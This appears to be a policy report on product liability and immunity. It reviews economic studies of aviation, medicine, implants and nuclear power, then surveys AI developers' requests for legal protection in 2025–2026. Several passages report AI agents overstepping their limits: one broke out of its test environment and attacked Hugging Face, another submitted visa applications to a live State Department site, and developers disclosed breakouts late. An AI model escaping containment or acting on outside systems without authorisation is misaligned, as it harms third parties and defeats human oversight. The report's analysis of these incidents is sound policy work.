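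About 70 percent of small planes were already more than 18 years old when the law took effect, so their owners immediately lost the right to sue the manufacturer. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used this change to study how owners and pilots behave without that right. Manufacturers decide on a model's safety features years before any plane of that model turns 18, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the people who own and fly the planes. The study matched a sample of 20,000 planes from the federal register for 1982 to 2003 to accident records, then compared older planes with younger ones before and after the law, controlling for model, age and year of manufacture.

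A plane's chance of an accident in a given year was about 0.74 percent, and it fell by about 11 percent when the manufacturer's liability ended. Planes that turned 18 in the years after 1994 showed almost the same drop. When the analysis was rerun as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the law caused the drop. Comparing only 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones gave a fall of about 15 percent, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The version of the paper published in 2012 put the overall reduction at 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

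Owners retired old planes sooner, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds. To measure precautions, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed on the weather alone, since the pilots in those accidents should resemble pilots in general. After the law, pilots in such accidents were more likely to have worn seat belts, filed a flight plan and had the plane inspected in the past year.

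The working paper estimated that the law prevented about 58 deaths a year, assuming that every kind of accident declined by the same proportion. When the paper analyzed each kind separately, only minor accidents had declined, by nearly 100 percent, a drop the paper itself considered implausibly large. In the published version, serious accidents that did not involve mechanical failure declined too. Some of the improvement came from people flying less, which is a loss to them.

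The study does not show whether manufacturers became less careful, because their designs were already fixed. The law would also have been a poor test of this, since a company that sold a new plane in 1995 remained liable for it until 2013 and so had nearly as much reason as before to design it safely. The result also depends on potential victims being able to prevent accidents. Pilots can, and they had supported the law because they wanted manufacturers to stay in business. People on the ground can do very little, which may be why Congress let bystanders keep their claims.

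Liability can also affect safety through prices. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that the aircraft industry's liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews argue that this cut sales of new planes by 90 percent, so people kept flying old ones, which raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which have more accidents. The early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates, so liability probably does not explain the whole fall in sales. But liability could plausibly reduce safety in this way wherever new products are safer than the ones they replace.

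### Patients who could not sue

Active-duty patients could not sue for malpractice at American military hospitals, but their spouses and children could. Active-duty patients could sue if they were treated at a civilian hospital under contract to the military. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared these groups in records from 2003 to 2013. Family members could sue at both kinds of hospital, so differences in their care between the two reflect factors other than lawsuits. Subtracting those differences from the ones for active-duty patients leaves the effect of being unable to sue.

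Sicker patients might choose different hospitals, so the researchers also looked at what happened when fifteen military hospitals closed and many patients had to go elsewhere. Both methods gave similar results. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that patients who could not sue received about 5 percent less care and 22 percent fewer diagnostic tests. They were no more likely to die or to return to hospital soon afterwards, though the researchers did not regard this as conclusive.

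The patients were younger and healthier than the public, so bad outcomes were uncommon. The appendix to Frakes and Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* reports that fewer than 1 in 200 died within 90 days of entering hospital, and about 1 in 65 had a recorded safety incident. A small increase in deaths would be hard to detect, especially because the comparison relies on a few hospital closures.

The doctors in this study had little money at stake even when their patients could sue, because the government pays successful claims against military hospitals. Lawsuits probably influenced them through scrutiny and damage to their careers. A company that expected immunity would lose the financial reason to be careful as well, so it might cut back more than these doctors did. It might also cut different things, because doctors who fear lawsuits can order tests of little value and bill someone else for them,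 whereas a company pays for its own precautions and has less reason to buy useless ones.

### When suppliers walk away

Liability can also stop a product from reaching people who need it. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a raw material and could afford to pay. Patients also sued suppliers of silicone for breast implants. Implants were a small part of these companies' business, so many stopped selling to implant makers altogether, including makers of heart valves and pacemakers.

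*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured the damage by counting American medical device patents filed between 1985 and 1995. It compared implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with devices that stay outside the body. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to patents for the other devices. American firms also cut back relative to foreign firms, which could buy their materials elsewhere. The paper estimates that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the injuries that some of them might have caused.

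In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempts suppliers of implant materials from liability if they play no part in designing or making the implant. The act is partly retroactive because it covers suits filed after it passed, even if the injury happened earlier. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer this recovery only as an illustration, and other changes over those years could have contributed to it.

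The 1998 law left the companies that designed and made the implants fully liable, so its example supports protecting suppliers who cannot control the final product. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics could face the same problem, because small start-ups depend on large suppliers that would be the obvious target for lawsuits if a start-up went bankrupt. In that comparison, DuPont resembles a company selling computer chips more than a developer that designs and trains a model.

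Vaccine policy gives weaker evidence that protection encourages new products. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) found that three policies were followed by a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials for new vaccines against the diseases they targeted. One was the 1986 law that sent injury claims to a fund. The other two increased demand by recommending hepatitis B vaccine for all infants and having Medicare, the public insurance for older people, pay for flu vaccine. The 2.5-fold figure combines all three, so it does not isolate the effect of limiting liability. An earlier version of the study, *Health Policy and Technological Change*, found no increase in patents or early-stage research, which suggests that companies were testing vaccines they had already invented. Neither version measures whether vaccines became safer.

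### Evidence that liability improves safety

The best evidence that lawsuits make products safer also comes from medical devices. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 large device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen faced mass litigation, totaling more than 215,000 claims, over products such as hip implants. During the litigation, which lasted about seven years, a sued company was about 40 percent less likely to apply for approval of a new device of the same type. Competitors selling that type of device also cut back, though by less.

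This looks like a limited version of the chilling effect that industry complains about. The companies did not slow down in other types of device, their patenting continued, and new products returned to the earlier rate about two years after the litigation ended. The companies may have delayed partly because a redesign during a lawsuit can help the plaintiffs argue that the original was defective.

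The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation were linked to fewer deaths and injuries than their earlier ones. Companies also filed more safety-related patents. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, because a device that attracts thousands of lawsuits is probably worse than average, so its replacement is likely to be better. Regulators may also have pressed the same companies to improve. But the increase in patents suggests that engineers were working on safety, which chance alone would not explain.

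Galasso and Luo also studied *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Supreme Court held that federal approval preempts many state injury claims over devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. Lawsuits over those devices then fell. Like the Roundup ruling, *Riegel* interpreted an existing statute, so it applied to injuries that had already happened. They used the decision to confirm their result on new products, but their evidence from it does not show whether the protected devices became more dangerous.

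Their other test shows that lawsuits depend on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration let manufacturers of about a hundred types of device report problems in a separate database that the public could not see, which collected 5.8 million reports. Public reports made litigation more likely, but hidden ones did not. Liability may therefore protect people poorly when only the company knows about the harm, even if the company has no legal immunity.

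Two earlier studies also suggest that liability can encourage innovation. Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, though companies with riskier products might simply spend more on both insurance and research. In 2017 Galasso and Luo found that inventors filed fewer medical device patents in states that had reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors had become less interested in equipment that prevents mistakes.

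Car accidents offer a more direct test because the law reduced the liability of the people who cause the harm. Under no-fault car insurance, which a number of American states adopted in the 1970s, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries and people can sue the other driver only in serious cases. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared states between 1970 and 1998 and estimated that no-fault laws raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent. A 2001 study by David Loughran, an economist at RAND, found no significant effect. Even a small effect would be notable because drivers, unlike companies, also risk their own lives in a crash.

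Hospitals may also become less careful when liability falls. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped malpractice damages for pain and suffering between 2003 and 2005, and found that preventable complications gradually increased in those states' hospitals compared with other states. Frakes and Gruber found no such harm among military patients, but they mostly measured deaths and readmissions in a healthier group. Preventable complications are closer to what malpractice law tries to deter, and a hospital's safety procedures may take several years to slip.

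### What kept nuclear plants careful

Economists have tried to calculate what the cap on nuclear liability is worth to plant owners. The cap works like free insurance for damage above the limit, so its value is the premium an owner would otherwise pay.

In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated from the premiums insurers charged for smaller losses and estimated the subsidy at about $60 million a year for each reactor before 1982, and $22 million under the stricter terms of 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and reduced the later figure to about $2 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at roughly $600,000. The highest estimate for the period after 1988 is more than thirty times the lowest, because each depends on guesses about accidents much worse than any the country has had.

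Even with the correct figure, we would not know how much less careful the cap makes owners. A large reactor sells around $1 million of electricity a day, so if the subsidy is worth $2 million a year, an owner would lose that much in two days of unplanned shutdown. The risk of such losses may be enough to keep plants well maintained without the threat of lawsuits. But the precautions that prevent breakdowns are not always the ones that would contain a disaster.

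Monitoring by other operators probably did more. The utilities' own mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the inspection body the industry set up after Three Mile Island. Trout describes a utility that ignored the institute's warnings. The institute took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. A lawsuit could have had a comparable effect on the managers only after an accident and several years of litigation.

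The case for the institute rests on the judgement of people who studied it rather than on measurement. It started work while the regulator was also tightening its rules, so their effects are hard to separate. Liability may have contributed through the shared levy, but in 1979 the levy was at most $5 million per reactor, too little to explain much of the response.

American utilities mostly served separate areas in the 1980s, so they could share safety information without losing customers. The operators' shared fear of another accident would be a weaker reason to cooperate on safety in an industry where firms expect to gain from a competitor's failure.

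### Why rare disasters are harder to study

Researchers could detect an 11 percent change in small aircraft accidents because there were 1,778 of them in 1993 alone. Suppose each firm in another industry has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in any year, and that expecting immunity doubles it. Researchers counting disasters would need about 2,300 firm-years of data from firms that expect immunity, and as many from firms that do not, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Ten firms would take about 460 years to produce that much data.

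Researchers also need to know which firms expect immunity. They could tell where liability applied under the aircraft law, which took effect once a plane reached a fixed age, and in military medicine, where some patients could sue and others could not. But no public record shows what managers believe Congress would do after a disaster, and firms in the same industry probably have similar beliefs, which leaves no obvious comparison group.

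Most of the studies cover people who knew in advance that the ordinary right to sue was gone. The aircraft and implant laws also applied to some earlier conduct, but researchers measured what happened after the laws passed. None of the studies measures whether a company takes fewer precautions because it hopes the government will later cancel claims against it.

Precautions are easier to observe than disasters, so after a grant of retroactive immunity, researchers could check whether similar firms cut more safety staff, ran fewer tests or reported more near misses than firms in industries with no prospect of protection. Aircraft manufacturers could provide another test, because the first planes sold after the 1994 law turned 18 in 2012. If the law led manufacturers to expect further protection, the models they developed after it might have more design faults than earlier ones, although improvements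 in technology would make the comparison difficult.

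## What protection have AI developers sought, and how do they invoke the national interest?

People are already suing AI developers over deaths, copying and the behaviour of software agents, which gives developers a reason to seek protection. Since March 2025 developers have asked for several kinds of relief, and the White House and members of Congress have offered other kinds. Supporters of these protections usually appeal to competition with China or to national security.

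### What developers could owe

In February 2024 Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. She sued the company that October. Tran (2026) explains in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* that her lawyers treated the chatbot as a badly designed product because claims over harmful speech run into the constitutional protection for free expression. In May 2025 the judge let the case proceed and said the company had not shown why a language model's words count as speech. This ruling was only preliminary, although Tran treats it as a clear ruling on defective design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

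OpenAI faces similar suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued it in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and seven more suits followed that November. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Raine had broken its terms of use. The families rely mainly on state injury law, which a federal statute could override.

Copyright claims involve much more money. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. Developers reply that training is *fair use*, an exception in American law that permits some unlicensed copying. In June 2025 a federal judge agreed that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but held that the company had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The legal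 maximum for wilful copying is $150,000 per work, which could have come to about $72 billion for the same books.

Claims over *AI agents*, programs that act with little supervision, are the least tested. In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a live State Department website. The department processed none of them.

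The victim of a runaway AI agent has an uncertain legal claim. The main federal hacking statute covers intentional access, and a developer can argue that it never meant its agent to break in. Negligence suits often fail when the loss is purely financial. Amazon's 2025 suit against the AI company Perplexity avoids the question of intent because Amazon alleges that Perplexity deliberately sent its shopping agent into customers' Amazon accounts without Amazon's permission.

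Developers may also be able to use Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Tran reports that no company has seriously raised it in a case about AI-generated text. OpenAI could have tried it when it was sued after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement, but it won in 2025 on ordinary defamation arguments. Tran thinks companies avoid the issue because a court might rule that a model's output is not speech, and they would then lose their free speech defence too. If a court did accept the Section 230 defence, it would also cover past conversations.

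### Relief from state laws in 2025

OpenAI wrote to the White House in March 2025, when officials were collecting ideas for a national AI plan. It proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government on security and receive liability protections in return, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. It counted 781 AI-related bills in state legislatures that year and argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with burdensome state laws.

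The company used its strongest national-interest language when it wrote about copyright. It said "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones lost fair use. Fair use differs from immunity because a court that accepts it finds the copying lawful. But such a finding would have much the same effect on the *New York Times* as immunity, and it would cover past copying.

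In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating" AI systems. Opponents argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* that this would block injury suits as well as AI statutes, because the Supreme Court has often treated court-made injury law as a form of regulation. The moratorium exempted general laws that treated AI the same as other technology with comparable functions, but opponents replied that AI usually replaces a person, so a court would have no comparable technology to consider.

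Their reading was plausible but far from certain. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a ban on state boat safety laws did not stop a man from suing over his wife's death, partly because the phrase "a law or regulation" most naturally means statutes and rules. The moratorium used similar words, but it also listed "civil liability" among the requirements that states could not impose, which would have helped a company argue that it barred lawsuits. The exemption might have allowed a claim over a faulty diagnostic tool, since hospitals already used older software for the same job. It would have been less useful to someone suing over a companion chatbot.

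If the opponents were right, the moratorium would have been partly retroactive. It would have restricted enforcement for ten years regardless of when the harm occurred, so a company could have tried to pause Garcia's case, which was then seven months old. Someone hurt in 2024 who had not yet sued might have had to wait until 2035, long after most states' filing deadlines. A plaintiff could have argued that Congress had not clearly covered pending suits. Courts never had to decide, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

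Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed narrower protection in June 2025. Her RISE Act would protect developers when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their tools to serve clients. If a radiologist missed a tumour because software had misread the scan, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. The developer would have to publish information about the model's design and known limits, and would lose protection if it had been reckless or fraudulent. Lummis mainly argued that clear rules would encourage innovation. The bill would cover only conduct after it takes effect, and will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

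### Misuse by other people

In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework for Congress. It recommended a single national standard on the grounds that inconsistent state laws would harm American competitiveness. Tran notes that it also advised against letting states penalize a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

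Suppose a criminal uses a model to plan the poisoning of a water supply. Under ordinary injury law, the victims could sue the developer if it should have foreseen such misuse and could reasonably have prevented it. The framework would block those suits even if the developer had ignored warnings. Even the gun law of 2005 allows suits against some companies that broke the law themselves.

A developer could not use this protection if its own agent attacked somebody's computers, because nobody else would have misused the model. Suicides are harder to classify. The framework would let states keep enforcing their child safety laws, and California already requires companion chatbot operators to have procedures for users in crisis. Tran expects such a rule to survive because it concerns the product's design. But she warns that a developer could challenge a broader duty, such as monitoring how customers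 use a model, by arguing that it punishes the developer for what those customers did. States might then avoid imposing such duties.

The framework includes no plan to dismiss pending suits, and as a recommendation it has no legal effect.

### The safe harbour in Illinois

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, filed in February 2026, offered developers much more protection. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" caused by its frontier model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to the summary in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), a developer could also qualify by accepting European Union safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

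Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. This threshold would have created a strange incentive, since a careless developer could owe the full amount if its model did $900 million of property damage but would owe nothing if it did $1.1 billion. A nuclear operator's liability, by contrast, stops growing at the cap but does not fall to zero.

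OpenAI backed the bill in April, saying the approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. It hoped that state laws would shape a national framework that kept the United States in the lead. Anthropic opposed the bill, and one of its lobbyists called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", a phrase Senator Feingold had used about the telephone companies.

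Munis also quotes two law professors who criticised it. Anat Lior of Drexel University said courts usually ignore a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous, so requiring proof of recklessness set a very low bar for developers. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that developers would get almost total protection in return for meeting a weak requirement.

OpenAI changed its position in May. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that the company's representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did not support the safe harbour and had simply been silent about it. That explanation is hard to accept, because the liability protection was the bill's central provision and the safety documents were the condition for obtaining it. The reversal suggests that publicly supporting such protection had become embarrassing.

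OpenAI and Anthropic then both endorsed SB 315, which requires the largest developers to follow published safety frameworks and hire independent auditors, with audits starting in 2028. Legislators passed it by a wide margin and sent it to the governor, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only the state attorney general can enforce the bill, so injured people cannot sue under it, but unlike SB 3444 it does not create a safe harbour from ordinary injury claims. An audit that found a neglected risk could help a plaintiff prove carelessness.

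### A national standard and an antitrust exemption

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use. Obernolte said a clear federal framework would help the United States lead the world in AI, and Trahan wanted the country to set the global standard.

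The draft would impose federal duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and could owe up to $1 million for each day they broke the safety rules, or at most $365 million for a full year.

Most injury claims would probably survive the draft, because a general rule against carelessness does not specifically regulate AI development. But if a jury blamed the way a company had trained its model, the company could argue that the jury was specifically regulating AI development. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. States could not add protection during the three years even if new dangers appeared.

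Developers have also wanted protection from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from colluding. If two companies agreed to postpone their most dangerous models, customers could sue them, since agreements to withhold a product are normally illegal. In June Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an exemption, which was printed in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would let companies share information about serious AI risks and coordinate delays if they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission.

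The listed risks include help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, and theft by countries such as China. To use the exemption, a company would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. It would not be exempt if either the Attorney General or the commission decided otherwise, so its protection would depend on officials, as the telephone companies' did. The amendment contains no clause about past conduct.

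Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill. Congress had still not passed the bill in early December.

### The Justice Department backs OpenAI

In September 2026 the Justice Department supported OpenAI against the *New York Times*, though the judge can still disagree with the department. This is the clearest case of the government helping an AI developer over past conduct. The department had also backed Monsanto in *Durnell*.

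If the court decides that OpenAI's training was fair use, the *Times*'s claims over that training will fail, and other publishers with similar claims will find it harder to win. The ruling would also help protect copying that nobody has yet sued over. The government would pay no compensation, and no member of Congress would have to vote for the result. The *Times* would at least have had its arguments heard, whereas the AT&T customers mostly did not.

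### Protection for reporting incidents

The White House responded to Anthropic's visa applications by demanding more reports. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called disclosure a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force specified no penalties for companies that did not disclose. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

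Reuters reported that task force members met on 12 November and discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes more specific guidance, in which officials urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months. It applies this guidance to AI companies. Reuters is the better source on who would benefit, because it relied on an administration statement, while Emergent sells software and gives the wrong date for the meeting. A bank attacked by hackers using an AI model would therefore probably receive leniency, but the developer of that model might not.

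Guidance to federal agencies cannot bar private lawsuits or stop state prosecutors. The guidance is retroactive in a limited sense, because a company that reports an incident afterward faces a smaller penalty. An agency could also change its mind after the 12 months, which would raise the same fairness question as the TikTok letters.

Some senators want a statute that would limit big technology firms' cyber liability and the states' power to take action against them. The privacy group EPIC criticises the proposal in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, arguing that data security is getting worse as companies deploy AI quickly.

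Banks and utilities are making a more modest request, that Congress extend until 2035 the protections in a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*). The law, which is due to expire in December 2026, protects companies for monitoring their systems and sharing what they find. It does not excuse poor security that let an attacker in.

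### Which proposals reach past conduct?

| Proposal | Protection | Would it affect past conduct? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission (March 2025) | Preemption, liability protections, fair use for training | Yes, for copyright | No statute; courts are deciding fair use |
| State law moratorium (May 2025) | Preemption for ten years | Possibly | Removed by the Senate |
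| RISE Act (June 2025) | Safe harbour for tools that professionals use | No | Not passed |
| White House framework (March 2026) | No state liability for other people's unlawful use | No such provision | Recommendation only |
| Illinois SB 3444 (February 2026) | Safe harbour for very large harms | Probably not | Legislators passed SB 315 instead |
| House draft (June 2026) | Preemption for three years | Little effect on injury claims | Discussion draft |
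| Antitrust exemption (June 2026) | Defence for safety cooperation | Probably not | Not law |
| Justice Department support (September 2026) | Help with OpenAI's defence | Yes, if the court agrees | Case pending |
| Senate cyber proposal (autumn 2026) | Limits on liability and state enforcement | No known provision | Proposal |
| Task force guidance (November 2026) | Leniency from federal regulators | Yes, for reported incidents, but not for private claims | Agencies decide how to apply it |

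None of these proposals is known to expressly order courts to dismiss pending injury suits, as the gun law did. "Probably not" in the table reflects the courts' presumption against retroactive laws, which a single added clause could overcome.

### The developers' case

The argument about China rests on the military and economic value of leading in AI. Developers cannot charge the public for national security, so they have too little commercial reason to keep that lead. An American verdict also burdens only companies that American courts can reach. If a Chinese laboratory trains on the same articles and wins the customers, the *New York Times* gains nothing, and the United States has less influence over how the technology develops.

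The argument about competition with China is stronger for copyright than for injuries. A Chinese company that sells a dangerous chatbot in Florida is subject to Florida's injury law, although a victim may struggle to collect. Chinese developers also face some liability at home. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou held an AI image service liable for reproducing Ultraman, a Japanese television hero, though it awarded only 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). For injuries, the national interest may favour liability, since it encourages careful testing, which would find security flaws that hostile states could exploit.

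Developers also point to conflicting state laws. A company usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a separate version for each state. One state might require a chatbot to alert the authorities about a suicidal user while another state's privacy law forbids it. Large companies can hire lawyers to manage such conflicts, but a start-up might avoid some states.

The 781 state bills OpenAI cited were proposals, and most state bills never become law. MultiState finds that the frontier safety measures in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions and enforcement rules. OpenAI has welcomed them as the basis of a national standard, calling the process "reverse federalism". Conflict between state laws is a more serious risk for chatbots and privacy, where states regulate many different things. Even there, Congress could settle a particular conflict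 without displacing injury law.

The strongest argument for protection is that reporting a near miss may give future plaintiffs their best evidence, so a company's lawyers have a reason to advise silence. Galasso and Luo's comparison of public and hidden reports on medical devices supports this concern. OpenAI and other developers disclosed several agent breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

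Mandatory reporting has left gaps in oversight. California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. European rules led OpenAI to notify the authorities but did not require an independent investigation.

Aviation rules encourage reports without cancelling victims' claims. An American pilot who promptly reports an accidental rule violation to a NASA programme can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but not if there was an accident or a crime. After a crash, the National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause. Federal law keeps those conclusions out of damages suits, but victims can still use the underlying facts. AI developers could have similar rules. Some reports will come even without them, since Anthropic reported its visa applications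 with no promise of protection.

### The critics' case

Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout argues in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that all these requests have a common aim. She says companies warn that their products may be catastrophic, then ask for a special regulator, an antitrust exemption and preemption of state law. She thinks they learned from Section 230 to expect special treatment for new technology, and that immunity could be worth trillions of dollars to them.

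Teachout mainly argues that existing law already deters companies from building very dangerous products. Liability made cars safer, and lawsuits forced drug makers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She adds that investors avoid products with large potential liabilities, so the prospect of lawsuits can stop a dangerous project before it causes harm. She also wants many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, because a company that captures one federal regulator would still face the others.

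The point about many enforcers is persuasive, especially when a single administration can support a company in court and offer it leniency elsewhere. Her account of investors is weaker, because they have put vast sums into AI companies whose executives openly discuss catastrophe, and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Investors may think a disaster is unlikely, or expect that the company would never pay for all of the damage.

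Teachout also groups requests that have different effects. A licensing agency could make developers more careful if people kept their right to sue, and an antitrust exemption might help companies delay a dangerous model. Her warning applies most strongly to proposals such as SB 3444, which would have removed liability for the largest harms in exchange for documents that the bill gave nobody the power to enforce.

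### Bills that would widen liability

Other politicians want developers to face more liability. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, so injured people could sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would settle the question Garcia's case left open. Another bill, the CLAIM Act, would widen developers' liability.

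After the agent attacks, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that liability would give companies a stronger reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. On 3 December 2026, the Justice Department took a more cautious position, telling companies in its guidance that it would prosecute AI-related crimes under existing law but would not act as a "general regulator" (Smalley 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*).

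The most important negotiations involve John Thune, the Senate majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. In September they were discussing a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also override state AI laws.

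The negotiators had not published the bill's text when Stan wrote, so its effect on victims was still uncertain. If injured people could sue a developer for breaching the federal duty, they might gain a clearer claim than state law gives them now. If only the government could enforce the duty and the bill also displaced state injury claims, victims would lose the right to sue, and a developer's liability would depend on whether the administration in power chose to act.

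## Would a government shield an AI developer after a disaster, and what could keep liability effective?

No AI developer has won immunity from injury claims, and the bills before Congress could widen or narrow those claims. A disaster would change the politics quickly, as the attacks of 11 September did for the airlines. Past grants of protection share several circumstances, which give some idea of how strong a developer's case for immunity would be.

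| Circumstance | Past example | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government requested the work or paid for it | Telephone companies, weapons test contractors | Yes for defence work, no for most products |
| The evidence is secret | Telephone companies | Partly, where models run on classified networks |
| Insurers refuse cover | Swine flu vaccine, nuclear reactors | Starting, mainly for businesses that use AI |
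| The firm has few substitutes | Makers of the DTP vaccine | One developer is replaceable, but the largest three together are not |
| Pending claims could ruin the firm | Airlines | Not yet |
| The firm threatens to stop supplying | Vaccine and reactor makers | Not over injury claims so far |

### Government work and secret evidence

In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and that agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis and simulations. He published this a day before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to drop its restrictions, so he had reason to stress how useful Claude was.

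Defence contracts would do less to win immunity for an AI developer than they did for the telephone companies. AT&T's customers sued over surveillance that the government had requested, while someone hurt by a chatbot or a runaway AI agent would usually be suing over an ordinary commercial product. The developer would have to argue that paying damages would leave it unable to serve the military, which is hard for a financially healthy company to show.

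Developers also cooperate with the government on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a federal institute test their models before release. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). After a disaster, a developer could present the accord as evidence of good faith, much as senators used the letters to the telephone companies. But those letters told the companies that a specific activity was lawful, while the accord covers how developers supervise themselves.

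A developer that broke its promises could be worse off in court than if it had never made them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight in the United States, because courts judge carelessness by what is reasonable, not only by what is usual. It cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. A plaintiff could cite the accord as evidence of which precautions the industry itself considered reasonable.

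Secrecy might help a developer more. The records of a hospital accident would be commercial, but the flaw that made the hospital's agents misbehave could also exist in the military's copy of the model, so the government could plausibly object to a public trial about it.

### Insurers begin to exclude AI

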